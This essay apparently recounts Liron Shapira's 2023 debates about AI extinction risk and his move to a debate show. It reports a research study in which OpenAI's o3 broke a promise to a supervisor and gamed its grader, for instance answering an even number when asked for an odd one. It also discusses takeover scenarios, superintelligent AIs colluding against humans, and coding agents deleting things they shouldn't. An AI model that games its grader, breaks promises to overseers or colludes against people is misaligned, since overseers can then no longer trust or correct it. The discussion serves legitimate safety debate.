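Pope asked where GPT-10 would have learned its bioengineering. He argued that a model gets good at something only from data labeled to separate good performance from bad, and that people can at least partly understand the labels. By this argument, an AI that writes moving poetry must have learned from poems that people had marked as good or bad, or from trying poems on readers and seeing which ones made them cry. Its ability therefore couldn't go far beyond what that feedback could teach it.

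The second half of that example weakens Pope's argument. An AI that tries out poems and counts the tears could become better than any human at making people cry. People would know what was being measured, but they wouldn't need to understand how the AI did it. An AI could learn biology from experimental results in the same way, and a rater who can recognize a good result still couldn't judge a new sequence before somebody made it. Pope's argument gives reason to think dangerous skills are less likely to appear from nowhere, but Shapira's argument only requires skills whose products people can't check in advance.

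Pope made a stronger point in the audience questions, when he said that an overseer needn't be as clever as the thing it oversees. He said people get their values from a fairly stupid system in the brain that hands out rewards and a much smarter one that learns from them. Shapira answered that this works because the smart part rarely does anything irreversible before the stupid part can respond again. So they disagreed partly about how many chances humans would get to correct an AI.

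Shapira also pointed out that Pope was more optimistic than OpenAI, which had started a "superalignment" project because it expected RLHF to fall short for superintelligence. Pope thought OpenAI was changing its views too little in response to the evidence. When Shapira asked whether RLHF would work on a superhuman system that maps goals to actions, Pope found the description too vague to answer. He expected real superintelligences to be systems that know a great many useful things and combine them well. He said current methods would work on such systems imperfectly, but "well enough to avoid complete extermination of the human race".

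After Shapira kept pressing, Pope gave his most important answer, which was that even if AIs became as general as Shapira feared, their training data would still determine what they used that generality for. He argued that an AI that generalised better would develop more unexpected abilities, but would also learn more from feedback about how to behave. Shapira never really addressed this, because he was still trying to get Pope to accept that AIs would become that general.

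### What o3 learned from its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports a directly relevant experiment on whether training had taught OpenAI's o3 to do what people want or what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as it rewards the right things, a model that aims for high scores behaves exactly like one that aims to help.

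To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of o3, both from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

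| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents hadn't made an honest model dishonest. The big change came from the belief that honesty scored well.

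Harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, gave a similar result. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and inconsistent on the other two. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also tried it on a different model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, that model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. The model noticed a stray block of text about a grader that rewarded even numbers,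 and answered 4.

This is an example of Shapira's clever student, and it appeared well before models were superhuman at everything. It also supplies what the gas argument lacked. Training may well have concentrated o3 on a narrow range of goals, as Pope predicted, but pleasing the grader seems to have been one of them.

Part of Pope's view still holds. The run had no safety training and didn't test RLHF as an alignment method, so the result can't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. The tendency came from training, which is where Pope told people to look, and wanting a high score is very different from wanting the planet's resources. But the difficulty of removing the tendency should worry him, because a model that is good at pleasing its grader can score as well as an aligned one, which leaves training with nothing to penalise.

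Some researchers have nonetheless moved towards Pope's optimism. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are still far from solved.

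### Beavers, Einstein and the Moon

Much of the Space was about how far a mind can go beyond what it has learned from, a question Pope thought had little to do with doom. Shapira's example was the Moon landing. He argued that evolution had adapted beavers to build dams over many generations, but nothing had trained humans on space travel, and they reasoned their way to the Moon. He told Jaffee that Pope had credited physics textbooks with reinforcing the necessary orbital mechanics. To Shapira this sounded like behaviourism, the school of psychology that treated everything people do as a learned response and left out thinking.

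When they turned to Einstein, Pope said that even special relativity drew on a lot of prior knowledge about what physical laws tend to look like. Shapira thought a pamphlet of such intuitions could lead to a long chain of discoveries. He also complained that Pope could connect any insight to some data, and he had a point, because Pope never said what would count as going beyond the data.

Pope did better on evolution. Shapira imagined the two of them looking at the fish and beavers of a million years ago, with Pope refusing to believe that any species would reach the Moon. Pope said he wouldn't have made that mistake, because most of what a beaver learns is lost when it dies, and a species that could pass on its learning would progress enormously faster. He argued that the human leap came from removing that bottleneck, and he saw no reason to expect a similar leap from AI.

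Shapira then said he didn't much care whether today's language models became general goal-achievers themselves. Somebody in a basement might modify an open-source model, he said, and any system that came close to being a general goal-achiever would become one. Pope granted that such a program could exist but thought nobody would find it by accident. He said of the person in the basement, "I don't think that misalignment gives you superpowers." He argued that computing power does, and that the people who don't want to die would have millions of times more of it. This was in effect his answer to the perpetual motion comparison. It assumes that computing power helps defenders as much as attackers, which is doubtful for something like an engineered virus. Pope worried more that AI would make it cheap for bureaucracies to monitor and control everyone.

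Pope also forecast that by 2028 AI would be something like the best programmer in every language at once, very fast and cheap to run. Much of that has come early. In a March 2026 live stream, *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC's Datacenter Ban*, Shapira said that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had in effect put seven of him at his company. Pope deserves credit for the forecast, but Shapira also expected fast progress, so it does little to show which of them is right. A better test is whether the 2028 system could copy a strawberry cell by cell. Shapira asked about this in the Space, and Pope said it probably couldn't, because there is little data or theory on how to do it.

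The evidence from mathematics is clearer. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, which Shapira covered on his show, and AI proofs of other famous open problems followed. No textbook contained the answers, so models can do more than fill in between things people already know. Pope's view allowed for this to some extent. He said that models pick up patterns of reasoning too, and when Shapira asked whether an AI could generalise better than Einstein, he answered "Clearly". But mathematics has a huge literature to learn from, and a computer can check a proof exactly, so the proofs don't show that a model could go equally far with strawberries, where data are scarce and mistakes are hard to spot. They also don't show what a model would use its reasoning for, which Pope considered the real question.

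### A tiny update

Shapira closed the Space by saying that he had "slightly updated", because Pope had made a future in which people survive "a little less impossible to imagine". He said he would have updated further if Pope had explained why the ability to optimise wouldn't keep generalising and run away. He found Pope's answer about textbooks and the Moon the weakest part. Pope agreed that this was the weaker part of his case, and that there was something mysterious about how far logical reasoning can carry a model past its data, but he mostly kept his position.

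By December, Shapira was telling Jaffee that he could argue Pope's side convincingly without being convinced by it. In the March 2026 stream, he called the change in his view "a tiny update" and admitted that he didn't really feel it. His view had changed because an intelligent person who already knew Yudkowsky's arguments still disagreed with them.

Claude Code had shifted Shapira's views more than Pope had. A caller on the stream argued that a robot sent out for coffee has no reason to take over the world first when it could simply cross the road. Shapira conceded this for current systems, which finish a job without trying to make all the money in the world, though they sometimes delete things they shouldn't. He would have predicted that an AI this capable of pursuing goals would run wild. He still thought it hadn't mainly because it couldn't, and he would update more if an AI that could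 outdo him at building a company also didn't run wild. Until then, he said, each useful product that doesn't end the world gives the optimists a few "Bayesian pennies" of evidence. Claude Code is probably stronger evidence than that, since he admits he would have bet the other way.

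## From arguments with Andreessen and the accelerationists to a debate show

Pope had read much of the same material as Shapira and took the danger seriously enough to estimate its probability. Many of Shapira's other opponents in 2023 thought the idea of extinction was confused. The best known was Marc Andreessen, who co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and later cofounded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On 6 June 2023 he published a 7,000-word essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". Fortune ran two articles about it the next day. Shin (2023) covered its promise of shared wealth and enormous productivity, while Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, covered its attack on "doomers".

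### Andreessen's case

Andreessen was optimistic about AI because people have improved medicine, science and nearly everything else by thinking harder about them, and he expected AI to give everyone more thinking power. Every child would have an endlessly patient tutor. He didn't expect mass unemployment, because cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, and making those things requires workers. His greatest fear was that China's government would lead in AI and use it to control people.

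Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error", which means giving something a property that things of its kind can't have, such as a weight to a number. He argued that animals fight to survive because evolution made them that way. In his view, AI can't want to kill anyone any more than a toaster can, because it is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.

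He also asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He wanted to know what would prove the doomers wrong and how anyone would recognize that AI was getting dangerous. He complained that the only reply he usually heard was that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen. His question is a better objection than the toaster comparison, because it would need an answer even if machines could have goals.

Andreessen divided the people calling for regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from America's ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely thought drink was ruining society, and the bootleggers made money selling it illegally. He thought the bootleggers in AI were chief executives who wanted rules to protect them from startups and open-source competitors.

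That is a problem for Shapira's posts about insiders, which relied on warnings that seemed to go against the speaker's interests. If strict rules would keep competitors out, a chief executive's warning may serve those interests. The warning could still be sincere, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

### Two threads in reply

Shapira answered on 22 June with a 10-post thread denying that rogue AI is a category error. He had the stronger argument on this point. The goal-to-action mapping that worried him doesn't require a system to be alive or have feelings. A chess program doesn't desire to win the way a person does, but it will still take your queen, whether or not we call that "wanting".

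But this only shows that the danger is coherent. If rogue AI were a category error, its probability would be zero, and Shapira gave good reasons to think it isn't zero. The probability could still be one in ten or one in a million. To justify 50%, he needed the rest of his argument, including his claims about foom and about how hard it is to choose an AI's goals.

The thread also doesn't rebut Andreessen's demand for a test. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to it, such as whether training gives models goals that their developers didn't intend. By December 2023 Shapira was naming observations that would make him more optimistic. Andreessen's own thesis also needs a test, because he didn't say what early evidence would show that AI was not going to save the world.

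On 14 July Shapira posted a 36-part thread accusing Andreessen of Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for explaining why opponents are wrong before showing that they are wrong. Lewis named it after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver, who as a small boy heard his mother say "Oh, you say that because you are a man" to his father, who had been arguing that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third.

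The charge is partly fair. Andreessen gave arguments first, and he warned readers that he normally wouldn't question people's motives before questioning the Baptists'. He then suggested that some of them exaggerated the danger to make their work seem important, that others were paid to worry, and that the movement had become a cult. He spent more of the section on these explanations than on showing that the doomers were mistaken. If his category error argument fails, there is little error left for those motives to explain.

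Shapira was in a poor position to complain, since his own posts also attacked opponents' motives. Motives matter when someone wants to be believed because of who they are. An investor in AI companies who says AI is safe deserves the same suspicion as a paid safety campaigner who says it isn't. But once either gives an argument, the motive no longer helps anyone decide whether the argument is right.

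In 2026 Andreessen was making a more practical argument. According to the notes to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, given "the messy reality of 8 billion people". Events could prove that claim wrong, and it bears on foom much more directly than the toaster comparison did.

### Debating aloud

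By August, Shapira was inviting people he argued with on X to record a video for his personal YouTube channel. That month he debated Alexander Campbell, a former trader at Lehman Brothers and Bridgewater who had founded the data company Rose AI. In *Gödel's Theorem Says Intelligence ≠ Power?*, Shapira (2025) summarised Campbell as claiming that superhuman intelligence doesn't necessarily bring vast power, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorem stops AI from getting too powerful.

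Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out dangerous AI. He proved that any consistent set of axioms that a computer program could list, and that is rich enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. But an AI doesn't need to prove every truth of arithmetic to design a virus or win a war, and humans working from fixed axioms have the same limit.

Campbell's claim about power is more serious. The cleverest people rarely run countries, and a brilliant plan may still need money, allies, factories and months of experiments. Shapira's usual answer was to define the danger by results. He and Campbell discussed goal-to-action mapping and Shapira's imaginary outcome pump, which always finds the best action for a goal. Such a machine would be powerful by definition, since it would also find ways to get the money and allies. But the definition doesn't establish that more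 intelligence would bring an AI anywhere near an outcome pump, which Campbell doubted.

They also spent more than ten minutes on China and existential risk. Andreessen's China argument was that if America slows down, China will win. This has some force if the chance of doom is small and the main question is who gets to use AI. If Shapira is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters much less which country builds one, and the rivalry is a reason to seek an agreement that binds both.

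Shapira also debated George Hotz, a well-known hacker who had founded a self-driving car company. Hotz had debated Yudkowsky in August, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosting, and Shapira says he debated Hotz a couple of weeks later. Some people told Shapira he had made the case better than Yudkowsky had. This seems to have surprised and delighted him, and in 2026 he still counted it among the signs that a debate show might work.

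Those compliments are hard to weigh because he is the only source for them. Other viewers did find the first debate unsatisfying. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, enjoyed it but complained that the two men never isolated their disagreements, so most of the discussion was "heat instead of light". Another viewer, in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, thought they had passed over foom too quickly and accused Hotz of arguing that, since nobody knows when superintelligence will come, it must be decades away.

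Yudkowsky had left room for improvement, and Shapira had the advantage of going second, when Hotz's arguments were already public. One of them was about whether several superintelligent AIs could cooperate with each other and leave humans out, perhaps by showing each other their programs. A commenter under *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate* thought this was the crux, and doubted that an AI could know whether the program it had been shown was the one the other AI was running. Without a solution, the AIs might distrust one another too much to act together, but humans might not be any safer in the middle of a war between them.

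### Nearly four hours with e/acc

In September, effective accelerationists invited Shapira to debate them in an X Space. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, favours building advanced AI as fast as possible, and X Spaces were the movement's usual venue. In diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), a transcript of an earlier Space, cofounder Beff Jezos said the movement began in late-night conversations of this kind. Forbes identified the pseudonymous Jezos as Guillaume Verdon around the start of December, as Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023) reported. Bankless described Verdon as a physicist, quantum researcher and founder of the AI startup Extropic.

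Jezos had a more personal reason for his optimism than Andreessen did. He said in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) that a mathematician or physicist can fall into a "doomer rabbit hole" and end up a nihilist. He had got out by studying the forces that produced life and intelligence and asking where they were heading. Critics sometimes took this to mean that he didn't mind if AI replaced everyone. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, called that a smear, because Jezos had said that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether markets would align AI by themselves.

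Markets punish faults that customers notice, so a company whose chatbot insults people will lose business and try to fix the chatbot. But Shapira was worried about an AI that behaves well only as long as it needs people's cooperation. Customers would have no reason to leave until it was too late.

The Space lasted nearly four hours. Its written record is the show notes to *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (Shapira, 2025), which list the topics with timestamps and identify the main objections but not Shapira's answers. Shapira had spent about an hour on foom, tools and agents, and mathematical objections when Bayeslord, e/acc's other cofounder, joined. Jezos arrived about nine minutes later.

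One of the mathematical objections involved eigenvalues. The speakers may not have meant precisely this, but in a feedback loop, the largest eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which each round multiplies the effect of the one before. If an AI raises its ability by 10 points and each later round of self-improvement adds half as much as the last, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20. If each round instead adds one and a half times as much as the last, the gains keep growing until something outside the loop stops them. Foom requires the factor to stay above one for long enough to matter, and nobody can work out that factor from the definition of intelligence.

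Limited hardware is one reason the factor might be low. An AI with a brilliant idea for improving itself may still have to wait for chips, and later in the Space the speakers discussed slow connections and limits on how many requests a server will accept. When Jaffee interviewed him in December, Shapira answered the point about chips by saying that we might have a "bigger hardware overhang than we realize", meaning that the world may already have far more computing power than a better algorithm would need, so that "one data center could be plenty". That's possible, but it is a guess about an algorithm that nobody has found. In April 2026 Andreessen still expected a shortage of computing power, which suggests that hardware remained a constraint on existing algorithms.

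The speakers also argued about chaos theory and the limits of prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors in measurement grow until a forecast is useless. An accelerationist could argue that if the future is chaotic, Shapira can't know that doom is coming, and an AI can't plan a takeover many steps ahead.

Neither version is very convincing. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. An AI wouldn't need a perfect forecast either, since it could correct its plan along the way, as a pilot does in turbulence. Chaos does make long, precise plans less reliable, which makes scenarios where an AI has only one chance to act and must get everything right less plausible.

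Speakers in the Space spent about 19 minutes on why an AI would exterminate people when it could have the rest of the galaxy, longer than they spent on hardware and chaos combined. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that left people their share would give up almost nothing. Shapira's comparison with trampled ants is the natural reply, since an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to leave them even a tiny share. An AI would also start on Earth, where the nearest materials are, and humans might try to switch it off or build a rival. The accelerationists' point still helps in one respect, because if sparing people would take so little, an AI that cared about them even slightly might do it, and developers wouldn't have to get its goals exactly right.

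The longest argument in the middle of the Space lasted about 26 minutes and was over an analogy with nuclear weapons. Shapira's heading for it is "Noise Canceling vs. Rubble". The question seems to have been whether good AIs could cancel out bad ones, as headphones cancel noise by playing the opposite sound. A second nuclear explosion only makes more rubble, but nuclear weapons can deter an attack, and nuclear powers have so far avoided using them on each other. Whether AI is more like the headphones or the bombs probably depends on the attack. Software companies can use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers find them, but there may be no equally quick defence against an engineered virus.

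Another heading mentions a 5% probability of doom by GPT-5. This was probably Shapira's estimate. If so, the uneventful release of GPT-5 in August 2025 hardly counts against him, since he had given survival a 95% chance.

The Space ended with almost half an hour on why Shapira was "e/acc at heart". He likes new technology and has spent his career building software. He said his opponents treated a dangerous superintelligence as an "illegal exception" to the rule that faster progress is always better. Jezos might not accept that wording, but it does show where they disagreed, since the two sides could agree about almost every other invention.

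Shapira has since written that this was the only time Jezos wasn't "too chicken" to debate him. Jezos did later debate another critic, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a critic of e/acc credited Jezos with some excellent questions that lacked good answers, but wished he would either stand by his bolder claims or disown them. The critic on LessWrong had accused Shapira of the same kind of slipperiness.

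### How many people were listening?

Shapira credits these debates and his viral posts with bringing him his first fans. He remembers "a very tiny number" of them urging him to do more. Nobody outside his circle seems to have recorded how many followers he had on X in 2023, how many people saw the viral posts, or how many listened to the Spaces.

Jaffee is the best outside witness. He called Shapira one of Twitter's most prominent AI safety advocates, but hosts often say such things about their guests, and this was only the tenth episode of his podcast. He also mentioned that people had made fun of a clip Shapira posted of himself being asked for his P(doom). Shapira agreed that he had taken "a good dunking". So his posts did reach people outside his own camp, although the episode doesn't show how many.

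The show's later figures suggest that Shapira's audience in 2023 was small. In a February 2026 talk, he reported about 2,000 watch hours per video, a thousand newsletter subscribers and $400 a month from YouTube advertising. The transcript also lists 150,000 YouTube subscribers, which looks like a mistake because 2,000 hours would be only 48 seconds per subscriber. He probably was prominent among AI safety advocates on Twitter and also had few fans, because there weren't many such advocates.

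Shapira also mentions leading chants at Pause AI protests and speaking for the doomers on *Dr. Phil* and the YouTube channel Jubilee, but he gives no dates. Pause AI began in the spring of 2023, so the protests took place between then and mid-2024. The television and YouTube appearances may date from 2024, so they can't show how well known he was in 2023.

### The last straw

Shapira said that "hate-listening" to other people's shows finally pushed him to start his own. Someone like Andreessen would go on a podcast and say that we weren't doomed because AI was just math, and the host would agree without question. Shapira had no comparable platform to respond from.

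He had a point about the hosts. In June 2023 Andreessen discussed his essay with a partner at his own firm on the firm's podcast, in a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). In Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, he answered some critics and discussed the doomers' favourite example, an AI that turns everything into paperclips. One of the hosts, Sriram Krishnan, was also a partner at the firm. Ben Thompson was more independent. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he told readers that he generally agreed with Andreessen but had tried to push back. But none of these hosts was a committed opponent, and Shapira wanted Andreessen to debate one.

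He started Doom Debates around June 2024, judging by his remarks that this was nine months after the e/acc Space and six months after the Jaffee interview. He expected it to be a YouTube version of his "Twitter slap fights", in which he would debate a different person each week, chosen from those who messaged him. He could afford to try because Relationship Hero paid his bills, and he worked on the show unpaid for its first year. He also liked the attention and thought he had the stamina to keep going.

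Shapira later republished some of the 2023 recordings on Doom Debates, including the Campbell debate in March 2025 and the e/acc Space that December. The Shapira archive lists the Pope debate under 25 March 2026, and the Jaffee interview was back in the show's feed by mid-May. In February 2026, Andreessen was still on Shapira's list of guests to get.
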